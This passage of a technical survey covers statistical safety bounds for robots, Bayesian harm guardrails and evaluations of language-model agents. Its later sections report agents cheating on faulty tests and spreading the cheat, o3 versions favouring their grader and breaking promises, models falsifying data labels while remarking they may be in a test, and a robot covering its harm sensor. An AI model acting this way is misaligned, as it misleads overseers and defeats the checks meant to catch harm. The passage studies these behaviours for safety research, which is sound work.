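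A second experiment put one drone among five others, with κ = 0.6. The robust method cut the radius from 8 metres to 3.8 after one round and to about 1 metre after five, while calibrating once left it at 1.31 metres. No method caused a collision, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction prevents accidents. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions in training and probably reacted little to the change of policy.

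### Robots that misjudge their own movements

The circularity can arise without any people. A robot's model of its own movements is usually more accurate for some actions than for others, so a margin based on past errors changes the actions and with them the errors. In June 2026 Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, extended the method to this problem, using two standard tools of control theory:

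- A control barrier function is a score that is non-negative only in the safe region, and the controller chooses actions that keep it from falling below zero.
- A control Lyapunov function is an energy-like score, as in the cart-and-pole certificate, that the controller's actions make shrink at a set rate.

Both conditions rely on the model, so the controller adds a margin for the model's error.

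In one example, calibration makes a safe system unsafe. A point must stay at or to the right of zero, but the model has the direction of control wrong, and a push to the right actually moves the point left. During calibration the policy pushes left, the point moves right, and every run is safe. With the paper's numbers, the 90% quantile of the model error is about 1.34. Given this margin, the controller pushes right, and would push harder if the margin were larger, so every run leaves the safe region.

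In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the target was for the model error to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. It did so in 66.8% of runs when the margin was calibrated once, in 87.2% with uncorrected recalibration, and in 99.8% with the robust method. The robust margin was less than 2% larger than the uncorrected one. All three methods kept every run safe, while a controller without a margin left the safe region in 73.8% of runs. The error can exceed the margin without the robot hitting an obstacle, because the margin protects against an error in the worst possible direction at every moment.

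### Where the sensitivity constant could come from

The guarantee for each round depends on β, which describes how strongly people react to a change in the robot's behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for β based on how much the robot and the pedestrian can each change from one step to the next. The β it gives grows exponentially with the length of the encounter.

For their own car and pedestrian, the formula gives at least 190, even if the two never come closer than the permitted 0.8. Changing the car's velocity by 0.01 throughout the 50 steps moves the car by at most 0.05, but the certificate would then need an allowance of 1.9. κ stays below 1 only if the planned velocity changes by no more than about 0.005 per unit of radius.

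They therefore suggest estimating the constants by running the policy at several radii and taking the steepest change observed. The chance that this estimate is too low adds to δ. The estimate also assumes that the change is not much steeper between the tested radii, as with the slope limit in safe Bayesian optimisation. In the real world, the engineer would have to try small radii on people before having a certificate for those radii. β compares how the same person would have moved under two policies, and an engineer can make that comparison only in a simulator.

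For some behaviour, no finite β exists. Suppose each pedestrian crosses if the car is more than some threshold number of seconds away, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 2 and 6 seconds. If the car arrives 0.04 seconds later, 1% of pedestrians cross instead of waiting, and their paths change by several metres. However small the delay, someone's path would still change by that much.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) can handle this case because it uses a constant to limit how much the probabilities of errors change between similar situations, measured in total variation. In the crossing example, this change is at most 1 percentage point, because only 1% of people switch.

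The prediction model takes the robot's planned actions as an input, so its predictions account for how people respond to them. The method divides the possible situations into regions and calibrates each one separately. If the probabilities change by at most 0.05 per metre, they can differ by up to 5 percentage points within a region 1 metre across. For a risk level of 10%, the robot then uses the 95% quantile of that region's errors instead of the 90% quantile.

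Smaller regions need a smaller correction, but each contains less data. Halving the regions' width in each of ten dimensions multiplies their number by 1,024. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating the constant from past operation or deriving it from physical limits on how people move. They acknowledge that behaviour can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing. A single constant large enough for such places makes the robot overcautious elsewhere, so they recommend a separate constant for each region, which gives the engineer more constants to justify.

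### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no sensitivity constant. It adjusts the radius after every encounter. In encounter t, the robot plans with the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the recorded errors. Let mₜ be 1 if the encounter is a miss and 0 otherwise. The next level is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ),

where γ is a small step size. A miss enlarges the radius, and an encounter without a miss shrinks it slightly. If αₜ falls below 0, the radius becomes infinite and a miss is impossible, so αₜ can never fall below −γ. Adding up the updates over n encounters gives

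average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₙ₊₁)/(γn).

With α and α₁ both at 10% and γ = 0.01, the average miss rate over n encounters can exceed 10% by at most 11/n, which is one percentage point after 1,100 encounters. This bound requires no assumptions about how people respond.

But the result is a long-run average and doesn't bound the risk in any particular encounter. A robot that never misses in 900 weekday encounters but misses in all 100 Saturday encounters still has an average miss rate of 10%.

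Wang and colleagues also object that the method reacts too late to a sudden change, because it enlarges the radius only after errors occur. With the settings above, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009. If people's behaviour changes so much that every error exceeds all the recorded ones, the robot can miss 12 times in a row before the radius becomes infinite. No path satisfies an infinite radius, so the robot then needs a fallback such as stopping, and the engineer must show separately that stopping is safe.

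## A Bayesian guardrail that allows for dependent data

Adaptive conformal inference limits how often a robot errs in the long run, but it doesn't bound the risk of its next move. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a guardrail that bounds the risk of each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail keeps a list of theories about the world, drops those that the data have made implausible, and blocks an action if any remaining theory gives it too high a probability of harm. The bound holds even if the data are dependent and the policy changes, but only if the true theory is on the list.

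A theory here is a rule that gives the probability of every possible next observation, given all earlier observations. Each theory starts with a prior weight. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The rescaled weights are the posterior.

Suppose a delivery robot could save time by crossing a frozen pond, and its data leave three theories.

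| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm if the robot crosses |
|---|---|---|
| The ice is thick | 90% | 0.1% |
| The ice is thin at the edges | 9% | 2% |
| The ice is thin everywhere | 1% | 60% |

The posterior-weighted average risk is 0.87%, so a guardrail that used this average with a 1% limit would let the robot cross. If the third theory is true, the real risk is 60%. A guardrail that uses the highest of the three predicted risks blocks the crossing.

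### With independent data, the truth wins in the end

The posterior converges on the true theory with probability 1 if the observations are i.i.d., the theories all make different predictions, and the true theory has nonzero prior weight. Convergence is faster when the predictions differ more. For example, if a fault occurs in 1% of trips and a rival theory predicts 2%, it takes about 2,200 trips on average for the odds to shift by a factor of 1,000 in favour of the true theory.

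Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the following rule gives a valid bound on the probability of harm. The rule is to multiply each theory's posterior by its predicted probability of harm, then use the harm prediction of the theory with the largest product. If that theory is not the true one, its posterior is lower than the true theory's but its product is at least as large, so its harm prediction must be higher. In the pond example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.006, so the bound is the third theory's prediction of 60%.

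However, the theorem guarantees only that the bound holds from some unspecified number of observations onward, and the operator cannot tell whether that number has been reached. The bound therefore has no known failure probability, so it is weaker than a safety certificate.

### A true theory that never recovers

Without i.i.d. data, the posterior may never converge on the truth. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories about a sequence of zeros and ones. The first observation is a 1 with probability δ under the true theory and with probability 1 under the false one. Every later observation is a fair coin toss under both theories.

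Suppose δ is 0.05 and each theory has a prior of 1/2. If the first observation is a 1, which happens 5% of the time, the posterior on the true theory falls to 0.025/0.525, or 4.8%. It then stays there, because the theories give the same predictions for every later observation. An agent can face the same problem if the only evidence that separates two theories comes from an event that happens once.

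### A floor under the posterior

Even in such cases, the posterior on the true theory is unlikely to fall very far. Let w₀ be the prior weight of the true theory and wₜ its posterior after t observations. The proof tracks Wₜ = 1/wₜ, which grows when the true theory looks less plausible.

1. Let z be the next observation, p(z) its probability under the true theory given the past, and m(z) the average of all the theories' probabilities for it, weighted by the posterior. By Bayes' rule, Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ × m(z)/p(z).
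2. Since z occurs with probability p(z), the expected value of the factor m(z)/p(z) is the sum of p(z) × m(z)/p(z) over all z that the truth allows. The p(z) cancels, and the values of m(z) add up to at most 1. So Wₜ is a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is never above its current value.
3. Stop the first time Wₜ reaches a level λ. As with the self-normalised bandit bound, Markov's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching λ, here to W₀/λ. This is Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939.
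4. Set λ = 1/(δw₀). Since W₀ = 1/w₀, the chance of ever reaching this level is at most δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior on the truth never falls below δ times its prior. In the example with two theories, W starts at 2, then rises to 21 with probability 0.05 or falls to 1 with probability 0.95, so its average is still 2. The floor can hardly be raised, as the same example shows. If the truth has a prior of 1%, the unlucky first observation lowers its posterior to 0.0505%, just above the floor of 0.05%.

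The proof does not use independence, because p(z) and m(z) account for the whole past. It also holds when the agent changes its policy. If every theory uses the agent's actual probabilities of choosing each action, those probabilities appear in both p(z) and m(z) and cancel.

Allowing for dependent data matters because a guardrail changes the data by blocking actions. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking affects what an agent proposes next, records of unguarded runs may not show how the guarded agent will behave. Ray also notes that a guardrail calibrated by conformal prediction may meet its guarantee by blocking everything. The Bayesian guardrail avoids the first problem, but it too may meet its guarantee by blocking everything.

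### Which theories count as plausible

To use the floor, the guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In this section, α is this plausibility threshold, and C is the risk level, which applies to each action.

If α is below δw₀, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is at least the true probability. In the pond example, α = 0.05 would remove the third theory and give a bound of 2%, while α = 0.005 would keep all three and give 60%.

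The bound holds simultaneously for every action at every moment, so an agent can search through any number of actions and take the most ambitious one that passes. The agent does not have to make the correction that a developer needs when choosing among twenty tested policies.

A simpler version of the bound skips the set and divides the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm prediction by δw₀. This version is usually too loose to be useful. For example, with δ = 0.05 and 1,024 theories that start out equally likely, a single theory with a posterior of 1% and a harm prediction of 1% puts the bound above 2, when any bound of 1 or more on a probability is uninformative.

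For the same 1,024 theories, the plausible set requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A rival theory then stays in the set, and can block any action it predicts to be harmful, until the data favour the leading theory by about 20,000 to 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit with 10 arms. Each arm has a random subset of the same ten features, and a hidden list specifies which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features on the list, and each pull adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature is either on the list or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories of what the list contains, all equally likely at first.

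The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds about 4.1, the average reward expected from the best arm. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocks every arm.

A valid threshold leads to so many refusals because, before the first pull, every theory is plausible, including the one in which all features yield reward. For an arm with five features, the average over theories gives a 14% chance of an explosion, but the worst theory gives 81%. With C = 10%, only arms with two features or fewer can pass. In about 57% of episodes, no arm has so few features, so the episode ends before the agent pulls an arm.

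Even if the agent can pull arms, it learns too slowly. If a rival theory is wrong about one feature, only the arms with that feature, about half of them, provide evidence against it. Reaching odds of 20,000 to 1 against the theory takes about 40 pulls on average, but an episode has at most 25.

The experiment compared several guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
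| Uses the true theory (for comparison only) | Near zero for small C, frequent at C = 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Zero for small C, frequent for larger C | Moderate |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths reduce it |
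| Rule for i.i.d. data | Few | Low |

Knowing the true theory did not prevent deaths at C = 10%, because small risks add up. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying. An operator who cares about whole episodes must therefore account for their length when choosing C.

The rule for i.i.d. data was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low α, even though the data here were not i.i.d. This experiment therefore does not show the rule failing. The rule was cautious because, when all theories have similar posteriors, the theory that predicts the most harm has the largest product, and the rule then behaves like a worst-case guardrail.

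The i.i.d. rule can fail when a misleading observation has lowered the posterior on the truth. In the earlier example, suppose the first observation was a 1, leaving a posterior of 4.8% on the truth and 95.2% on its rival. The agent considers an untried action that causes harm with probability 50% under the truth and 3% under the rival. Multiplying posterior by harm probability gives 0.024 for the truth and 0.029 for the rival, so the rule picks the rival and gives a risk estimate of 3%. A plausible set with α just below 0.025 still contains the truth and gives an estimate of 50%.

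If operators raise α until the guardrail becomes useful, it may underestimate the harm of the most dangerous actions even when its overall record is good. In the experiment, the highest harm prediction in the set still exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. (Above α = 0.00098, the theorem guarantees nothing.) But most of these overestimates were for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the harm.

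### If no theory on the list is true

The guarantee allows for dependent data, but it requires the list of theories to include the true one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with prior weight are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which favors one false theory over the other by about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. As the tosses continue, the favored theory will change repeatedly, so the posterior will be almost certain of each false theory in turn.

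Bengio and colleagues reply that with i.i.d. data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory may understate the risk of a particular action. They also suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong. These bounds would not require one theory that is correct about everything, but finding them is left as an open problem.

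A very broad list is more likely to include the truth, but it lowers the threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the wider research programme, favours theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. If the prior halves with every extra bit of description, a true theory that takes 100 bits has a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰. Excluding an equally long rival theory then takes about seven times as much evidence as in the bandit experiment, which is feasible if the two theories predict different data.

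More data cannot rule out a theory whose predictions match those of the true theory on everything so far and differ only on an untried action. An example is the theory that ice which has held on every previous crossing will break on the next. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such theories could cause the guardrail to block harmless actions, however large the data set.

The operator also has to know roughly how much weight the prior gives the truth, since α must be below δ times that weight. Like the norm bound in safe Bayesian optimisation, this weight comes from outside the data.

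### Computing the posterior

The experiment used only 1,024 theories, few enough to list them all and compute their posteriors exactly, which is impossible for theories of the real world. Matt MacDermott, a co-author, agreed in a 2024 forum post of the same title as the paper that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is probably the hard part. The post describes the aim as a safety case that includes proofs, rather than a formal proof of safety.

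Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate the posterior. In principle, these estimates improve with more computing power, even if the data stay the same, so more powerful systems could also have tighter safety bounds.

The plausible set is harder to approximate than the posterior average because it depends on theories with very small weights. Suppose the true theory's weight has fallen to its floor of about 0.00005. A program that draws 1,000 theories at random from the posterior would include the true theory less than 5% of the time, and it would need about 61,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including it. The errors in the estimates may also be non-random. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator, but they have no solution yet.

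### A corrupted record of harm

The data may record harm incorrectly. Suppose a cleaning robot has a sensor that reports spills. The correct theory defines harm as a spill, while a rival theory defines it as a sensor report of a spill. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is. If the robot covers the sensor, the recorded data will match the rival theory, and the posterior on the correct one will fall.

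Bengio and colleagues reply that a sufficiently low α will probably keep both theories in the plausible set until the record first fails. If the first theory also counts covering the sensor as harm, the guardrail will block the first attempt. This protects against only the first failure, because once the record is wrong, the data no longer follow the true theory and the lower bound on its posterior no longer holds.

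### Imitation without episodes or resets

An agent can be less cautious if it can ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies the same plausible set to an agent that copies a demonstrator. This agent learns in a single run that never resets, whereas DAgger's guarantee requires many runs that each start afresh. Learning in a single run suits tasks such as driving, where the agent may not be able to start over after a crash.

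The theories here are models of how the demonstrator chooses actions. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. Suppose the demonstrator turns left 70% of the time under one model and 50% under another, and otherwise turns right. The imitator then turns left with probability 50% and right with probability 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it lets the demonstrator choose.

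While the true model is in the plausible set, the imitator's probability of choosing any given action on its own is never higher than the demonstrator's, so it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. The true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight.

The imitator also asks less and less often. For A possible actions, the cubes of its probabilities of asking have an expected sum of at most

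Aα⁻³(24/w + 12).

This limit is extremely loose. With two actions, 1,024 equally likely models and δ = 0.05, it is about 4 × 10¹⁷, so an imitator that asked at every step would reach it only after that many steps. The bound on rare harmful events is also weak. Over 1,000 steps, it falls below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below roughly e^(−75,000,000).

The imitator did much better than this in a small simulation with about half a million models. It chose restaurants for three demanding clients, who would leave if the recommendations didn't fit their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. By the clean-record formula, this supports the claim that a client would leave in at most 14% of runs.

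Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name two main weaknesses: the assumption that the true model is on the list, and the choice of α, on which they cannot offer general guidance.

### Mentors and disinterested predictors

Developers often limit a reinforcement-learning agent by penalising it for moving away from a trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty is unreliable if the agent has only a Bayesian prediction of the trusted policy. They propose a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

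In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) instead make the agent cautious by giving it a prior that allows for a very large loss, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new strategy and much to lose. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random moments so that the agent can learn from them.

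They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that it will not be the first to cause any new event that a simple rule can identify. The guarantee does not cover more complicated kinds of harm. The prior must again give the true environment nonzero probability, and the ideal agent cannot be computed.

The mentors also have to work for a long time. At step t, they take over with probability t^(−1/3) and then act for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, these random takeovers alone account for about 70% of actions around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth.

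LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio co-leads, is developing a predictor that could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is unlikely to give this predictor hidden goals, because it never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too much compared with staying silent.

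This guardrail uses the posterior's overall estimate of harm instead of the estimate from the worst plausible theory. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, so it does not bound the risk under the true theory. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. For these, the paper recommends safety margins and withholding uncertain answers, without calculating how large the margins should be.

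The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins. The other is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Neither can be calculated directly in practice. Tests can show that a proposed value is too low but cannot prove that it is high enough.

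To suggest how small the share could be, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that can cause large-scale harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a predictor's errors on similar questions are likely to be related. If one predictor in a million overlooks the same warning sign in every conversation, and this causes all 10,000 errors, the share is at least one in a million.

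## Language-model agents: test runs that are neither independent nor current

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. No one can yet compute the posterior that a Bayesian guardrail would need for such an agent, so developers run the agent many times in test scenarios and count failures. These runs often repeat a few scenarios, and the agent that people use may differ from the one tested.

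### Forty runs of the same scenario

Suppose a tester runs an agent 40 times in each of 25 scenarios and sees no harm. If all 1,000 runs were independent, the clean-record formula would put the harm rate at no more than 0.30% with 95% confidence. But runs of the same scenario are not independent. If something in a scenario leads the agent to delete a user's files, the agent will probably do so in many of the 40 runs, and otherwise all 40 will be clean.

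Let v be the variance of a single run's loss, m the number of runs per scenario, and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The total loss in one scenario then has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, the amount by which correlation multiplies the variance. Dividing the number of runs by it gives an effective sample size. If m is 40 and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 12.7, so 1,000 runs count as about 79 independent runs. With 79 runs, the clean-record formula gives a bound of 3.7%.

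This last step needs a check because, as with the foggy-camera robot, a variance calculation alone does not justify using its result in the clean-record formula. For a given harm rate and correlation, a clean record is most likely when a few scenarios account for all the harm. In the worst case here, 11% of scenarios are dangerous, and the agent does harm in a third of its runs in each of them. The chance that none of 25 randomly chosen scenarios is dangerous is then 5%, and the overall harm rate is again 3.7%.

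The table compares four designs, all with ρ = 0.3 and no harm.

| Scenarios × runs | Effective sample size | Bound from the design effect | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 40 | 79 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 25 × 400 | 83 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 250 × 4 | 526 | 0.57% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

Running each scenario ten times as often adds almost nothing, while spreading the same 1,000 runs over more scenarios helps a great deal.

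0.30% is still a correct bound on the average harm rate over those same 25 scenarios, because repeated runs of a fixed scenario can be independent. The larger figure applies to the wider population of situations from which the tester drew the 25. Gray Swan, a security startup, uses 25 scenarios in the public tracker of agent cheating that it launched in December 2026. Repeated runs can rank models accurately on such a list. To predict how often a model will cheat in other work, testers need to know how strongly the runs correlate, and they need scenarios that resemble a random sample of that work. The second condition is doubtful even when the first is met, because test designers usually write scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

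A tester cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because it contains no harms to correlate. Counting each scenario only once gives a bound that is valid for any ρ. With 25 clean scenarios, that bound is 11.3%, and lowering it to 1% requires 299 clean scenarios.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out the corresponding corrections for model evaluations. A clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the mean within each group of related results before squaring them, so a group that errs in one direction counts as one large error. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, Miller's clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones, and a factor of three corresponds to a design effect of nine. After a clean record, every deviation is zero, so the clustered standard error is also zero and the tester has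 to use a bound like those in the table.

These calculations also assume that the tester notices every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search the records of test runs for cheating. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful runs, an upper bound of 3.7% on the rate of detected harm becomes 4.7% for all harm.

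### Agents that copy one another

A developer may test agents one at a time and then deploy them in teams that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how sharing work affects cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and required the agent to report a problem it couldn't solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

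Of 60 agents working alone, 4 cheated. If those runs had been independent, Hoeffding's inequality would have put the cheating rate at no more than about 22%. In teams, agents with the same model and the same rule against cheating could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

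Part of the effect came from the instructions. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the single agents who received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and did not receive it. A test of single agents can therefore mislead even before any copying occurs if its instructions differ slightly from those in use.

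To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. In the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating also depended on the problem, since nobody cheated in any of the 3,055 submissions on the second one.

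Catching the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In teams, after one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted.

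A small error rate for single agents can become a large one for a network. Suppose an agent working alone cheats in exactly 0.1% of runs. In a network of 256 such agents, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. If every first cheat then spread to 30% of the network, the average cheating rate would be about 7%, roughly 70 times the rate for single agents. (A single slip might spread less than Vaid's planted agent, which cheated again every round.)

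Agents in one network influence each other, so a tester estimating how often cheating breaks out has to count networks instead of agents. Twelve networks without an outbreak would support only the claim that at most 22% of networks have one.

Some models may resist this influence. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. If these runs were independent, the upper bound on its cheating rate would be 3.5%. But most of Vaid's experiments ran each of 14 problems six times. If this one did too, the bound is 8.5% when runs on the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, and 19% when the correlation is unknown. Vaid's own comparisons between conditions account for differences between problems.

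All of these tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. There is less evidence from real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents that shared a message board. But the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread. Vaid avoids this problem by choosing which agents see a cheat. Vaid also recommends that evaluations of new models let agents see one another's graded work.

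### Training after the test

Even a perfect test of independent runs applies only to the version that the tester ran. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, show how much further training can change an agent. They studied saved versions from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether a version followed its developers' wishes or the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. Ordinary tests cannot separate the two when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers created a conflict:

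1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, that describe a grader with one preference and company leaders with the opposite one.
2. They trained one copy of a version on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

In one task, the agent had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 runs per cell.

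| Version | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If a tester had certified the earlier version with the first set of documents, using Hoeffding's margin for 300 independent runs, the upper bound on how often it broke its promise would have been 47%. The later version broke its promise 87% of the time. With the second set, the later version was safer than the earlier one, so the tester could not even have assumed that training makes an agent worse. The documents themselves made the earlier version more honest under both conditions, so these rates are not those of the unmodified versions.

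The later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless questions of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations. This change may depend on the model or on how its developer trains it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect.

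Importance weights, which helped a hospital judge a new dosing rule from old records, are of little use here because an agent's run consists of many small choices. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose further training never raises the probability of any token by more than 1%. Over 1,000 tokens, the probability of a particular output can grow by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. To certify that the new version causes harm in at most 1% of runs, the tester would need about 6.3 million independent runs of the old version, all without harm.

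Outside testers often work with an unfinished version. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists the organisation's evaluations of models before release, including an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, which it tested for three days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41–51% of Astra's samples contained remarks that it might be in a test. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

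A tester could treat such remarks like the human takeovers of the supervised cart and count every run that contains one as a run that might have ended in harm outside a test. The bound would then be at least 41%, and it would still assume that the model always mentions its suspicions.

### Predicting which behaviours training will spread

An old test might still be useful if the tester could predict how training changes an agent. Several recent papers treat training as a form of natural selection among behaviours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

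The basic mathematics is simple. Suppose each update multiplies the weight of a behaviour by exp(cA), where A measures how much better than average its reward is and c is a small learning constant. The share of runs that show a given trait then changes by approximately

c × Cov(A, trait).

This is a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in high-reward runs, even if the trait itself earns no reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial problem. The researchers kept the reward fixed and varied, among other things, the trait's correlation with the rewarded quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the Price equation closely tracked both changes.

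Selection of this kind can quickly make a certificate false. Suppose an agent deletes files in 0.1% of runs, and the odds of deletion double every 100 updates because it tends to occur in runs that finish sooner and earn more reward. A tester who runs the agent 299 times has a 74% chance of seeing no deletions and, if so, will certify a harm rate of at most 1%. That certificate is true at first but becomes false after about 330 more updates. After 1,000 updates, the agent deletes files in about half of its runs.

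*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses similar equations to make predictions before reinforcement learning starts. The developers measured how common each behaviour was at that point and how much the reward favoured it. After they fitted one constant on a single run, the corresponding equation predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. They also used these predictions to suppress unwanted habits such as unnecessary formatting.

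A correlation of 0.79 is useful to a developer, but it is not an upper bound on harm. Average reward is also much easier to predict than a rare failure. To predict the spread of a harmful behaviour, the tester has to estimate its covariance with reward, and cannot do this if the behaviour never appears in a test run. In the artificial problem, a trait cannot spread if no available action displays it. A tester who has never seen the behaviour cannot tell whether it is unavailable to the agent in this way or merely rare.

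*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to consider how a rare way of reasoning could come to dominate. In the model, thinking about the grader helps in more kinds of task than other habits do, so training on sufficiently diverse tasks makes it dominant even if it is very unlikely at first. If real training works this way, a developer who broadens an agent's training after a test should be especially wary of relying on the old result.

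### Agents that edit themselves

An agent can also change without further training by rewriting its own prompts, code or tools after seeing test results. Wang and colleagues ask when such a self-improving agent can still learn reliably from limited data.

Their answer depends on the family of all prediction rules the agent could ever reach through its edits. They measure the size of this family by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. They prove that, when data are drawn independently from one distribution, reliable learning is possible whatever that distribution is if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Limiting each edit separately is not enough, because a family with a single rule has VC dimension 0, but an agent that can move through an endless series of such families may be able to reach rules that fit any data at all.

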